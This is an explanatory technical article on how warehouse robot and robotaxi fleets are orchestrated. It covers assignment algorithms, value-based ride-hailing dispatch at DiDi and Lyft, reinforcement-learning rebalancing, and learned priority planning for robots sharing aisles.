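# Fleet orchestration of autonomous vehicles and robots with learned task allocation: safety and accountability

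## What a fleet orchestrator decides

Fleet orchestration is the central coordination of many autonomous machines that share a space and a stream of work. Warehouses use it to move wheeled robots that carry shelves and boxes, and robotaxi companies use it to send driverless cars to passengers. The orchestrator is the software that assigns tasks, sets priorities and authorises movements for the whole fleet. Programmers used to write all of its rules by hand, but some parts are now produced by machine learning, using records of past operations or practice in a simulator.

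Amazon's robot fleet began in 2012, when the company bought Kiva Systems, whose robots bring whole shelves to workers so that they don't have to walk the aisles. In October 2026 Amazon was operating more than a million robots, according to Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026). When Amazon announced the millionth, its network covered more than 300 facilities, so the total combines many fleets, each coordinated on its own floor. Symbotic, a company that builds automated warehouses, runs its robots in dense storage. Its chief technology officer, James Kuffner, says in *The Bottleneck for Dense Storage Isn’t Robot Performance. It’s the Traffic* that a large site has more than 1,500 robots, with well over 100 active on each storage level. The planning software there runs on hundreds of processor cores and replans roughly every five seconds.

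Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo had 4,000 vehicles on 19 October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026). Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* gives an interim goal of 8,000 by the end of 2026. Caixin's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026) listed the fleet size of Apollo Go, the Chinese company Baidu's robotaxi service, as undisclosed in May, when its rivals Pony.ai and WeRide had more than 1,700 and about 1,000 cars. Hart's *Baidu apollo robotaxi freeze china* (2026) put the Wuhan part of Apollo Go's fleet at reportedly more than 500 cars. In November, Baidu (2026) reported activity in 30 cities and about 34 million autonomous kilometres for the third quarter. That is about 370,000 kilometres a day, which would take about 1,850 cars if each drove 200 kilometres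 a day, but the 200 is a guess, so the fleet estimate is just as uncertain.

### One task, from arrival to reassignment

Suppose a shop orders a case of tinned tomatoes from an automated warehouse, and the lorry leaves at four o'clock. The order enters the orchestrator as a task with a pick-up point, a drop-off point and a deadline. In task allocation, the orchestrator compares the robots that are free, or soon will be, and gives the task to one of them. It then computes a route, which must specify times as well as places because dozens of other robots are moving through the same aisles. According to Kuffner, the robots assigned the most urgent cases at Symbotic plan first, and their paths become moving obstacles that every later path must avoid.

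A robot that has a route still needs the orchestrator's permission to drive it. The orchestrator gives this permission by releasing the robot's plan one part at a time. Plans go out of date quickly. If a robot picks up its case ten seconds late, it may reach every later crossing ten seconds late, and the orchestrator may have to hold another robot back until the first has passed. *FLEET* (Rivera, Byrd and colleagues, 2025) tested a small version of this with two four-legged robots, one carrying a thermal camera and the other an ordinary one. Both had to inspect the same two spots, and only one could work at a spot at a time. The scheduler released each step once the steps before it were complete.

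Each machine carries out its own tasks. Amazon Robotics' paper *DeepFleet* (2025) describes floors on which a central coordinator issues the tasks and each robot can only drive forward by some number of marked locations, turn by 90 or 180 degrees, load or unload, or wait.

If an aisle is blocked or a robot breaks down, the orchestrator may have to give the tomatoes to another machine. Rivera and colleagues trigger replanning when a task finishes, when a delay passes a threshold, when sensor readings contradict one another, or when a robot meets a new obstacle. Their system keeps the plan stable by starting from the existing schedule and rescoring only the affected tasks. An orchestrator can also reassign tasks too readily. Gerkey and Matarić (2004), in *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*, mention a robot football team whose designers set stricter conditions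 for exchanging roles because the players swapped too often.

A robotaxi ride passes through similar stages, from the passenger's request to the choice of a car and a route. But the operator doesn't control the road or other traffic, so the car has to determine when it can safely enter a junction.

The onboard software, a separate system from the orchestrator, makes that judgement. It detects obstacles, steers and brakes, and keeps a legged robot upright. The driving software is the first place to look if a car brakes too late for a cyclist, but not if forty cars with sound driving software all arrive in one narrow street, where the first thing to check is whatever sent them there. The boundary between onboard software and orchestrator can move. FreightWaves' *Robots drive $10B Amazon investment for European fulfillment centers* quotes the head of Amazon Robotics on the next generation of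 Proteus, a robot that carries carts. He says that a worker states what needs doing and the robot works out "the priority, the route, the timing". When Amazon announced that version, it was still testing it in its laboratories and planned to deploy it in Europe in the first half of 2027.

### The assignment problem

The simplest form of allocation is arithmetic. In this example, three robots are free and three tasks are unassigned, and the table gives the minutes each robot would need to reach each task.

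| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Robot B | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| Robot C | 7 | 8 | 6 |

Suppose the orchestrator takes the tasks in order and assigns each one to the nearest free robot. Task 1 goes to A (2 minutes). A is also the nearest to task 2 but is already taken, so task 2 goes to C (8), and B is left with task 3 (10). The total is 20 minutes. A slightly better rule picks the shortest time in the table, crosses out that robot and that task, and repeats. It pairs A with task 1, C with task 3 and B with task 2, for a total of 17. The best total is 13, with B on task 1, A on task 2 and C on task 3. A is closest to task 1, but B takes only two minutes longer to do it, whereas neither of the other robots can do task 2 quickly.

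Let c_ij be the cost of giving task j to robot i, and let x_ij be 1 if robot i takes task j and 0 otherwise. The problem is to choose the x_ij that minimize the sum of all c_ij · x_ij, with exactly one task per robot and one robot per task. Three robots have only six possible assignments, so all of them can be checked, but 300 robots have far too many. The Hungarian method, which Kuhn published in 1955, avoids this search. On this table, it first subtracts from each row its smallest entry (2, 4 and 6), then from each column its smallest remaining entry (0, 1 and 0). These subtractions lower the total cost of every complete assignment by 13 and leave no negative entries, so no assignment can cost less than 13. Pairing B with 1, A with 2 and C with 3 uses only entries that are now zero, so it costs exactly 13. In tables where the zeros do not allow a full pairing, the method shifts further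 amounts between rows and columns until they do.

Gerkey and Matarić define a robot's utility for a task as the expected quality of its work minus the cost, or zero if the robot cannot do the task or the cost is at least as high as the quality. A robot with quality 20 and cost 10 therefore has the same utility as one with quality 15 and cost 5. Repeatedly picking the best remaining robot-task pair guarantees at least half of the best possible total utility. Giving each new task to the free robot with the highest utility for it guarantees at least a third, and no rule can guarantee more without forecasting tasks or reassigning robots. These guarantees do not apply to minimizing total travel time. If the 10 in the table were 1,000, the nearest-robot rule would produce a total of 1,010 minutes, while the best total would still be 13.

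Speed is a weak reason to use the simple rules on a table of this kind, since Gerkey and Matarić found exact solutions to problems with 300 robots and 300 tasks in under a second on a 700-megahertz processor. The table itself is the harder problem, because its entries are estimates, new tasks keep arriving, and in a crowded warehouse the time one robot needs depends on where the others are going.

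The taxonomy that Gerkey and Matarić proposed, which later work still uses as a starting point, sorts allocation problems by whether a robot handles one task at a time or several, whether a task needs one robot or several, and whether the orchestrator assigns tasks only for the present or schedules them over time. The tomato order, like a taxi ride for one party, involves single-task robots and single-robot tasks. A car that pools passengers handles several tasks at once, and a load too heavy for one robot is a multi-robot task. Only the simplest combination, with one task per robot, one robot per task and no scheduling ahead, reduces to the table above. Once the orchestrator schedules ahead, the problem becomes strongly NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case exactly in a practical time. The taxonomy also assumes that tasks are independent. *A comprehensive taxonomy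 for multi-robot task allocation* aimed to cover dependent tasks as well. A survey by Sims (2022) lists the categories that later work added: no dependency, dependency within one robot's schedule, dependency across the schedules of different robots, and complex dependency. Warehouse congestion creates dependency across schedules, since a route given to one robot can make another's longer.

Designers can respond to congestion by solving allocation and routing together, or keep the two separate and accept some mismatch. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) review the field in *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* and find that joint methods give better overall plans but require heavy computation, while separate methods suit large fleets and continuous operation. Routing alone is difficult. Kuffner notes that finding the best set of collision-free paths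 for many robots is NP-hard, and that at Symbotic's scale the realistic aim is a good plan computed quickly.

### Central and decentralised control

To solve the whole table, an orchestrator needs all of it in one place. The main alternative is an auction, in which robots bid for tasks. Each task has a price, and each robot bids for the task that offers it the largest profit, meaning its own valuation of the task minus the price. Prices rise on contested tasks until no two robots bid for the same one. For the simple assignment problem, this decentralised method produces an allocation as good as the central solution.

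Central solvers and auctions differ in how many messages they need. Gerkey and Matarić calculated that with n robots and n tasks, a central solver needs n² messages to collect every robot's utility for every task, while an auction often needs far fewer. They judged that central control was probably the better choice below about 200 robots. Symbotic's sites have well over 200 robots and still plan centrally, probably because a warehouse planner already tracks every robot's position and can compute travel costs without requesting them from the robots.

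Exact central scheduling can outperform auctions on harder problems. When Rivera and colleagues replaced their exact scheduler with an auction, the average success rate on simulated household tasks fell from 0.59 to 0.50. The two methods did equally well when subtasks could happen in any order, but the auction did worse when the order mattered or the robots had different skills. Each team had two members, so the result offers little guidance for a fleet of a thousand. According to Li and colleagues, the main weakness of central methods is that they need reliable communication and complete information. Both are easier to provide in a warehouse, where the operator owns the floor and usually the wireless network, than on city streets. In either setting, a fault in the central software can affect every machine that depends on it.

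### Where learned parts fit

Much of the research on learned orchestration uses reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. A program tries an action, usually in a simulator, and receives a number called the reward. In a warehouse, the reward might be one point for each delivered case, minus a small amount for every second a robot spends waiting. The program then adjusts itself so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. The resulting rule for choosing actions is called the policy.

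Many actions pay off only later, so the program often learns a value function as well: an estimate of the total reward still to come from a given situation. A common form is

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where s is the situation, r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over what may happen, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a certain reward of 10 at the third step adds 8.1. For a fleet, the useful value function estimates the future benefit of having a machine in a given place at a given time, and a ride-hailing dispatcher can weigh that benefit against the pick-up time when it compares cars.

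A learned model can also be used only for forecasting, without reinforcement learning. Amazon Robotics trained the DeepFleet models on recorded robot movements to predict what the robots would do next. The most accurate of the four designs was trained on about five million robot-hours. When the researchers tested its 60-second forecasts on data from seven warehouse floors that they had kept out of training, its estimate of the share of time robots lose to congestion was off by 3.4 per cent, compared with 187 per cent for a design that treated the floor as an image. Other software has to turn such a forecast into a different route or schedule before it affects the robots.

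A learned component can instead fill in the table and leave the solving to conventional software. In Rivera and colleagues' system, a language model reads a short profile of each robot and scores its suitability for each task from 0 to 1. An ordinary optimiser then assigns the tasks under fixed rules, such as that no robot does two things at once. Adding the scores to a system that already had the optimiser raised success on tasks that needed particular skills from 0.27 to 0.67. A bad score can send the wrong robot, but the optimiser's rules still prevent a double booking. Learning can also set the order in which robots plan their paths. *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (2026) reports that this raised throughput in simulations by an average of 25 per cent over random orders.

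In the systems that rely most on learning, a model produces the entire plan. Rivera and colleagues compared their system with SMART-LLM, in which a single language model splits up the job and assigns the parts. Their system averaged 0.59 and SMART-LLM 0.57, though SMART-LLM was slightly ahead on tasks with a required order. Those tests used GPT-4o and a small open model, both well behind the models of late 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what a language model could now do alone. The better argument for keeping an optimiser is that it can offer guarantees. Li and colleagues observe that learned allocators often struggle to ensure that assignments are free of conflicts. Gerkey and Matarić describe a similar trade-off in L-ALLIANCE, a 1998 system that learned its assignment rule from experience. When well trained, it could beat the simple best-pair rule, but it was not guaranteed to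 find the optimum.

Operators rarely disclose which of these arrangements they use. Amazon says DeepFleet coordinates its robots and improves their travel time by 10 per cent. The DeepFleet paper describes forecasting models and lists congestion forecasting, adaptive routing and rescheduling as intended applications, but does not explain how a forecast would produce that saving. Kuffner presents the learned priority orders as research in simulation and describes a production system that sets priorities by delivery deadlines. He does not say whether that system also uses a learned component. An outsider who sees a robot or robotaxi waiting in the wrong place therefore usually cannot tell whether a trained model or a hand-written rule put it there.

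## Learned task allocation: estimating what an assignment is worth

The most detailed public accounts of learned allocation in daily use come from two ride-hailing companies, DiDi in China and Lyft in the United States. Their cars have human drivers, who can log off or turn down a trip, so the results only partly apply to robotaxis. But the orchestrator's job is much the same. Every few seconds, it matches a batch of waiting passengers with a batch of free cars.

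DiDi's basic version scored each possible pair of car and passenger by pick-up distance and solved the assignment problem to minimize the total. In *Ride-hailing Order Dispatching at DiDi via Reinforcement Learning*, Qin, Tang and colleagues explain why DiDi did not score pairs by fare, which might seem a better way to raise drivers' income. When passengers outnumber cars, a solver that maximizes fares gives the cars to the most expensive trips, even if the cars have to drive further to reach them. In batch after batch, it can also pass over a passenger who wants a short trip. This problem is called starvation, and it means that some requests wait indefinitely while the system serves others.

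Distance has a weakness too, which *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes from Lyft's experience. When free cars are scarce, the nearest one may be far away, and the long drive to the pick-up keeps it unavailable for longer, leaving even fewer free cars for the next passenger. Neither distance nor fare accounts for where the trip leaves the car.

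### Scoring a trip by its destination

Value-based dispatch adds the destination to the score. The value function V(s) is here the expected future earnings of a free car at place and time s. Azagirre and colleagues illustrate it with two drivers who start work in Oakland at seven in the morning. One earns $300 before logging off and the other $150, so the value of being in Oakland at seven is $225. The score for giving a request to a car is then

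score = r + V(s′) − V(s)

where r is the fare, s′ is the place and time at which the trip ends, and s is the car's present place and time. The orchestrator computes this score for every feasible pair, and an ordinary solver finds the set of pairs with the highest total.

Suppose a car stands in a zone worth 4 and two requests are open.

| | Fare | Value of destination | Value of present zone | Score |
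|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request 1 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Request 2 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 11 |

Request 1 would be chosen on fare alone because it pays 2 more, but request 2 has the higher learned score because it leaves the car in a zone worth 5 more.

Subtracting the value of the car's present zone doesn't affect this choice, since the car starts from the same zone either way. It matters when several cars could serve the same request. Request 1 scores only 3 for a car in a zone worth 9, so the solver favors sending the car from the zone worth 4 and leaving the other where work is plentiful.

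Lyft's formula has two refinements. It multiplies the destination's value by a discount that grows with the length of the trip, and it scales the change in value by the probability that nobody cancels:

score = r + (1 − p)(γᵈV(s′) − V(s))

Here p is the probability of cancellation, d is the trip's duration, γ is the discount factor and r is the expected fare.

Scores of this kind value each car separately. If forty requests in one batch end in the zone worth 7, all forty get the same bonus, although the fortieth car to arrive will probably find much less work than the first. In *Atomic Proximal Policy Optimization for Electric Robo-Taxi Dispatch and Charger Allocation*, Dai, Wu and Zhang (2025) note more generally that adding up individual scores is theoretically suboptimal because it does not fully capture the cars' joint effect on the fleet.

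### Learning the values, and how they go stale

The software learns V from completed trips by temporal-difference learning, which corrects each estimate using the fare just earned and the estimate for the place where the car has ended up. After each trip it applies the update

V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + γᵈV(s′) − V(s))

where α, the learning rate, sets how far one trip can move the estimate. Without discounting or cancellations, the expression in brackets is the same as the score above. If the car takes request 2 and α is 0.1, the value of its starting zone therefore rises from 4 to 5.1. Value spreads backwards in this way: once an airport has a high value, the districts that send passengers there gain value as well. Lyft treats a car's waiting time as a series of four-second trips with no fare, so values sink where cars stand idle.

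DiDi's simplest version stores the values in a table, with one entry for each map hexagon in each time slot of a few minutes. Chouaki, Hörl and Puchinger (2025), in *A review on reinforcement learning methods for mobility on demand systems*, note that a table holds no information about a situation until a vehicle has encountered it, and that the number of entries grows exponentially with the number of features. Lyft instead calculates each value as a weighted sum of factors for map squares, time slots and vehicle types, so a trip from one spot also improves the estimates for neighbouring spots.

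DiDi later used a neural network to estimate these values. According to *A Deep Value-network Based Approach for Multi-Driver Order Dispatching*, errors in the learned values can grow through later calculations and cause abnormal behaviour across the whole system, so DiDi's engineers constrained the network to give similar values to similar situations. Lyft also considered a neural network, but Azagirre and colleagues judged it not transparent enough to run in real time in such a critical component.

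All of these estimates depend on the future resembling the past. Suppose an evacuation empties the second zone in the worked example, so a car arriving there will find no passengers and the zone is worth 0. The true score of request 2 is now 8 + 0 − 4 = 4, below request 1's score of 8. But the table is indexed only by place and time, so it still lists the zone at 7, the same as on any other Tuesday evening. The software therefore computes a score of 11 for request 2 and sends the car into the evacuated zone.

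Continuous learning reduces how long the error lasts but does not prevent it. The choice changes only when the stored value falls below 4. If each report from the zone moved the estimate a tenth of the way towards zero, that would take six reports (7 × 0.9⁶ is about 3.7), all from cars already there. It could take more, because the update for an idle car uses the estimated value of the same place four seconds later, which is just as out of date.

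A hard rule works faster. Lyft's solver chooses only from a permitted set of pairs, and DiDi applies business rules after its model produces scores. Either company could therefore exclude every trip that ends in a closed zone, provided someone knows about the closure and enters the rule.

### DiDi and Lyft in service

DiDi's method dates from *Large-Scale Order Dispatch in On-Demand Ride-Hailing Platforms* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2018). *RideGym* (2026) credits that paper with first scaling reinforcement learning to ride-hailing, and many later dispatchers keep its division between a learned value and a conventional matching step. DiDi's early systems learned offline. Engineers trained the values on stored trips, then used them unchanged for an extended period, such as a week.

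A later DiDi system learned while it ran. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes one module that solved the matching every two seconds and another that updated the value table every ten. According to the survey, it was the first dispatcher of this kind to run as the primary system in a major international market. The design also included a component that would learn which pairs to discard before matching, but DiDi did not deploy it at scale because its production system had no simple way to query the fleet's overall performance in real time.

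Lyft started its project in early 2020, when the pandemic made its past data a poor guide to demand. Its system also updates driver values continuously. Azagirre and colleagues show that in Miami, the value of a driver rose above the previous week's level on New Year's Eve, as demand grew and drivers became scarce, then fell in the last two days of the week.

Lyft tested the new matching with switchback tests, which turn the new algorithm on and off for a whole region at a time. Giving it to only half of the passengers would have changed where drivers were, which would have affected the other half too. In a simplified version of a switchback test, a coin toss decides whether the new algorithm runs from midnight to one on the first Monday, the next hour gets the opposite setting, and the following week reverses both. Most measures took two to three hours to settle after a switch, because the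 software could move drivers only by giving them trips that passengers had already requested. Lyft therefore needed to keep each setting for more than four hours. It also discarded the data around each switch and ran the tests for a month.

The share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13 per cent, passenger cancellations fell by 3 per cent, and five-star ratings rose by 1 per cent. Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year and introduced the system in all its markets in late 2021. The test design supports the first three figures well. The revenue figure also depends on Lyft's internal estimation models, and nearly all the authors were current or former Lyft employees.

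An early version recommended poor matches in what the paper calls "a nontrivial number of cases" because it didn't account for some complexities of the marketplace. Co-author Sébastien Martin says in Kellogg Insight's *At Their Best, Self-Learning Algorithms Can Be a “Win-Win-Win”* (2023) that a lasting drawback is that the people involved don't always know what is going on. For example, a pricing team that runs an experiment can't easily interpret its data if the matching is changing at the same time. An investigator asking why a car went to a particular street would face a similar problem, unless the company had logged the values in use at that moment.

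Hand-written formulas are still in use. *GenMatch* (2026), a study in five cities in DiDi's international markets, describes the production system there as a pipeline that predicts the outcome of each pair, combines the predictions in a hand-written value function and passes the result to a separate solver. The study tests a single model that produces the whole matching instead.

### Robotaxi fleets in simulation

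A robotaxi operator can order an empty car to drive anywhere, which Lyft could not. Researchers call this rebalancing. Tresca, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-taxi Fleet Coordination at Scale via Reinforcement Learning*, use a learned model for only one of three steps and conventional optimisation for the other two. First, an optimiser assigns idle cars to passengers to maximise profit. A neural network then sets the share of the remaining idle cars that each region should have, and a second optimiser finds the cheapest set of empty trips that produces that distribution. The network applies the same calculation to every region and its neighbours, so it can run on cities with different numbers of regions.

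All of their results come from simulation. On a 16-region model of New York, the system made a profit of $33,900, compared with $30,700 for spreading idle cars evenly and $35,400 for an optimiser with perfect information about future demand, which no real operator could have. The system's profit was about 4 per cent below the optimiser's, although the paper's text gives the gap as 1.6 per cent. Most of the gain over the even spread came from spending less on empty driving.

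In a more detailed simulation of Luxembourg, with traffic lights and congestion, the learned system made $36,700 in the afternoon peak, slightly less than the $37,400 made by an optimiser that used an imperfect demand forecast. Its passengers waited 133 seconds on average, compared with 281 seconds under the optimiser. But it spent about three times as much on empty trips, so the shorter waits came with more traffic.

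Dai and colleagues use learning for more of the decision. Their program takes the cars one at a time and chooses whether each should serve a trip, move empty, charge or do nothing. It updates its record of the fleet after every choice, so each decision takes account of the earlier ones. In a simulation of 300 electric cars in Manhattan, based on real trip records, the program earned 91 per cent of a theoretical upper limit. A simpler rule, which takes the most lucrative requests first and sends the best-charged of the nearest few cars, earned 81 per cent. The program still reached 89 per cent when the researchers banned empty repositioning, so its advantage came mainly from choosing which trips to serve. Training took four hours on 30 processor cores.

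In that model, demand varies through the day, but the average pattern repeats every day. The 91 per cent therefore measures performance on ordinary days, not during an evacuation or after a concert is cancelled.

Tresca and colleagues split the work between a network and optimisers, which has a practical benefit for safety. The optimisers can enforce a restriction introduced after training, such as a new local regulation, without the operator having to retrain the network. If the network issued every order directly, it would be harder to guarantee that the fleet obeyed the restriction.

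### Language models as allocators

A language model can also assign tasks without a value function. In *RobotFleet*, Gupta, Asbery and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a list of household tasks, each robot's abilities and some facts about the surroundings, and asked it to choose a robot for each task. They compared its assignments with those of an integer program, a type of optimisation with yes-or-no variables, which minimised the number of tasks given to the busiest robot and gave no robot a task it lacked the abilities for. In both cases, GPT-4 had already broken the goals down into tasks in one of three ways. The table shows the percentage of time the simulated robots were idle.

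| How GPT-4 planned the tasks | 3 robots, 5 goals: integer program | 3 robots, 5 goals: GPT-4 | 5 robots, 10 goals: integer program | 5 robots, 10 goals: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One list for all goals | 81.1 | 74.7 | 60.0 | 90.0 |
| One dependency graph for all goals | 37.6 | 46.2 | 60.0 | 52.5 |
| A separate graph for each goal | 35.0 | 56.9 | 42.9 | 68.1 |

The integer program left robots idle for less time in four of the six comparisons. This is weak evidence, because some of the averages have a spread of about ±22 points, and how GPT-4 planned the tasks mattered as much as which allocator was used. Every simulated task took a fixed time and succeeded, so the test could not measure the consequences of a bad assignment. The researchers also ran demonstrations with two real robots, but steered the arm by remote control because its learned grasping failed too often. GPT-4 is also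 much less capable than the models of late 2026.

Newer models might close the gap in idle time, but the integer program also guarantees that no robot gets a task it cannot do. That guarantee is limited in RobotFleet because the software infers the required abilities from keywords in the task description, and could miss a requirement if the wording is unusual. If the program finds no valid assignment, the system hands tasks to the robots in turn, and the paper doesn't describe any check that they can do them. In a warehouse, stopping and alerting a person would be safer.

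Language models' slowness limits their use in ride-hailing. *LLM-ODDR* (2025) uses a language model to dispatch and reposition cars at one-minute intervals, while DiDi's online system works at two-second intervals. *RideSkill* (2026) uses a language model to improve the dispatch algorithm itself.

### When demand departs from the training data

The evacuation example is an extreme case of distribution shift, in which a system operates under conditions that differ from those in its training data. Tresca and colleagues tested a milder case by suddenly moving demand to one neighbourhood in their Brooklyn simulation. The table gives average profits in thousands of dollars.

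| Controller | Ordinary demand | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, trained on this city only | 56.4 | 24.7 |
| Learned, trained across several cities | 56.2 | 49.8 |
| Optimiser with an imperfect forecast | 56.5 | 47.5 |
| Optimiser with perfect foresight | 57.2 | 57.5 |

The first three are practically equal under ordinary demand, so an operator who tested only on ordinary days would have no reason to prefer one of them. After the shift, the controller trained on a single city made less than half its usual profit. Training across several cities removed most of that loss and reduced the practice runs needed in a new city from 10,000 to 10.

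Growth can also cause a shift. *RideSkill* notes that learned dispatch policies perform strongly under their training conditions, but that developers must retrain them for each new fleet size, demand pattern or business objective. If Waymo's dispatcher relies on learned values, the company will have to retrain it regularly during its planned fivefold growth.

In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Task Assignment Under Distribution Shifts*, Garces, Castro and colleagues (2026) asked what a planner should do once its forecasts start to fail. They simulated six monitoring robots and three delivery robots on hospital floors, using about 93,000 real nursing requests from a Boston hospital. The 168 test days came from weeks of unusually high, medium and unusually low demand. The planner never commits a robot to a request that is only predicted, but before each assignment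 it draws 20 possible versions of the coming requests, simulates an hour of work under each and picks the option with the lowest expected cost.

To limit the effect of bad forecasts, the planner gives predicted requests less weight when recent predictions have been wrong, and it can withdraw assignments that robots have not yet started. The researchers tested these two methods separately and together, and measured the average wait in seconds.

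| Planner | High demand | Medium demand | Low demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither defence | 49.25 | 34.23 | 25.65 |
| Less weight on forecasts | 49.39 | 33.70 | 25.17 |
| Withdrawing unstarted assignments | 46.78 | 32.18 | 24.36 |
| Both | 46.01 | 31.88 | 24.28 |

Trusting the forecasts less barely helped by itself, and on the busiest days it made no real difference, because it changes only future decisions and the robots already hold assignments based on the bad forecast. An orchestrator that detects an evacuation would face the same problem with cars already on their way, so it needs to be able to recall them as well as correct its estimate.

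The gains were modest. A simple queue that sent the quickest available robot also completed every request, and the full planner mainly shortened delays for the requests that waited longest. The planner took about two minutes per decision, which is acceptable in a hospital where requests arrive five minutes before the robots may serve them, but much too slow for a ride-hailing service that matches every two seconds.

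A system that adapts quickly and fully to one unusual evening may do worse on the next normal one. *MobiWave* (2026), a method for rebalancing autonomous fleets, measures both recovery and forgetting. It defines recovery as the first point after a change when performance returns to within 5 per cent of what it would have been without the change, and forgetting as the performance lost on older data after an update.

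### Comparing published results

The percentages in these studies are hard to compare because each depends on its own simulator. *Reproducibility in the Control of Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Systems* (Li, Alharbi and colleagues, 2025) found that papers in this field often leave important assumptions unstated. For instance, papers that model traffic as a continuous flow between regions often omit how the flow becomes a route for each car. Other models assume that passengers arrive at a constant rate, or that they leave at once if no car is free. Five of the study's ten authors also worked on the robotaxi paper by Tresca and colleagues, which published its code and data.

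The choice of model determines which failures a test can reveal. A model of flows between regions may predict the fleet's total profit quite well, but it represents forty cars in one narrow street the same way as forty cars spread over a whole district. Models that track each vehicle can show the difference, but they require much more computation for large fleets.

Li and colleagues propose a checklist for authors. Two projects from 2026 go further by providing common software for testing dispatchers. *RideGym* offers a standard interface for large ride-sharing systems, and *OpenHail* offers one for electric fleets, where sending a car to charge leaves fewer available for passengers. *OpenHail* builds on an earlier simulator that uses trip data from Manhattan, which Dai and colleagues also simulated.

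## Learned priorities: which machine goes first and which waits

Two robots with sensible tasks can still meet head-on in an aisle, where one has to give way. Many warehouse planning systems settle such conflicts by giving the robots a priority order and planning their paths in that order.

The basic method, prioritised planning, dates from a 1987 paper by Erdmann and Lozano-Pérez. The software gives the first robot in the ranking its quickest path, ignoring the other robots. The second robot gets the quickest path that avoids the first, the third gets the quickest path that avoids both, and so on. Ma, Harabor and colleagues (2018) write in *Searching with Consistent Prioritization for Multi-Agent Path Finding* that the method is popular because it is fast. But a bad ranking can produce slow paths or none at all.

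### A corridor with one passing place

Suppose cells 1 to 5 lie in a row, with a side bay off cell 4. Robot A has to get from cell 1 to cell 5, and robot B from cell 5 to cell 1. A robot can move one cell per step or wait. Two robots can't share a cell or swap places. If A comes first in the ranking, the plan looks like this:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
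| Robot A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Robot B | 5 | 4 | bay | bay | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A drives straight through. B pulls into the bay to let A pass and arrives three steps later than it would have on an empty floor.

If B ranks first, it drives straight through and reaches cell 1 at step 4. A needs four steps to get into the bay, but B passes cell 4 at step 1. A can't stay where it is either, because cell 1 is B's destination. The planner therefore finds no valid path for A. A solution exists in which B waits at cell 5 for three steps so that A can get into the bay, but prioritised planning never makes a robot wait for one that ranks below it.

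If the bay is off cell 3 instead, both planning orders fail. Each robot's quickest path reaches cell 3 at step 2, so whichever robot plans second can't get into the bay in time. Ma and colleagues use similar small maps to prove that some solvable problems have only one workable order and others have none.

They also describe a common case in which all the robots can reach their destinations under any priority order. If each robot can stand at its starting point and at its destination for as long as necessary without blocking others, a low-ranked robot can wait at its starting point until the robots above it have arrived. Warehouse designers can provide for this with parking places off the main routes. Low-ranked robots may still wait a long time, and Ma and colleagues show that even on such floors the best plan may not fit any fixed ranking.

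Ten robots can be ranked in about 3.6 million orders, so a real fleet cannot try them all. One common rule ranks the robots with the longest journeys first, because those with short journeys can better tolerate a delay. Symbotic's production system, as Kuffner describes it, ranks by delivery deadline. Ma and colleagues developed Priority-Based Search, which starts without a ranking. When two paths collide, it tries placing one robot above the other, and it backtracks if that produces no workable plan. It solved problems with 600 robots in under a minute, on floors where any order would have worked, but that is too slow for a warehouse that replans every few seconds.

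### How RL-RH-PP learns the order

In March 2026, researchers from MIT and Symbotic published *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation*, which describes a method that learns the ranking. In this method, called RL-RH-PP (reinforcement-learning-guided rolling-horizon prioritised planning), a neural network proposes the ranking and a conventional planner computes the paths.

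"Rolling horizon" means the software plans further ahead than it commits to. In the main tests it planned 20 steps, carried out the first five and then planned again, with new tasks for any robots that had finished theirs. A simulation of 800 steps therefore had 160 planning rounds.

The researchers first built a version without learning, RH-PP. In each round it draws several orders at random, runs the planner on each and keeps the order with the lowest cost:

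cost = Σ (eᵢ + β·sᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the length of robot i's path, and sᵢ is 1 if the planner found no valid path for that robot and 0 otherwise. The researchers set β to 100, so an order that leaves one robot without a valid path has to save about 100 cells of driving elsewhere to be chosen. RL-RH-PP keeps this selection step but gets its candidate orders from the network.

They treat the choice of order as a partially observable Markov decision process, which is a series of decisions made on incomplete information, each affecting the situation in which the next one arises. The full situation includes every robot's position and list of goals. The network receives only each robot's shortest path through its coming goals, computed as if the other robots were absent. These paths show where routes are likely to overlap. After each round, the training program calculates a reward:

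reward = −(1/N) Σ (dᵢ + 1000·cᵢ + 1000·sᵢ)

N is the number of robots, and dᵢ is robot i's average distance from its queued goals after it has moved. The term cᵢ is 1 if the robot's next five planned actions are all waits, and sᵢ again marks a robot without a valid path. If 100 robots are on average 30 cells from their goals and none are stuck, the reward is −30. If two of them stall, it falls to −50, the same drop as if every robot were 20 cells further from its goals.

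Training aims to maximise the total reward over many rounds. A version trained on the immediate reward alone learned faster but ended with lower throughput, so part of the benefit comes from avoiding jams that would form later.

The network stores a list of learned numbers for each cell of the map and represents a robot's path as a sequence of these lists. It processes the sequences with attention, a calculation of how strongly each item should influence the others. It first applies attention along each robot's path, which links the robot's present position to where it should be 15 steps later. It then applies attention between robots at the same step, which can detect that six of them are due in one cross-aisle at once. Several layers of this produce a summary of each robot's situation.

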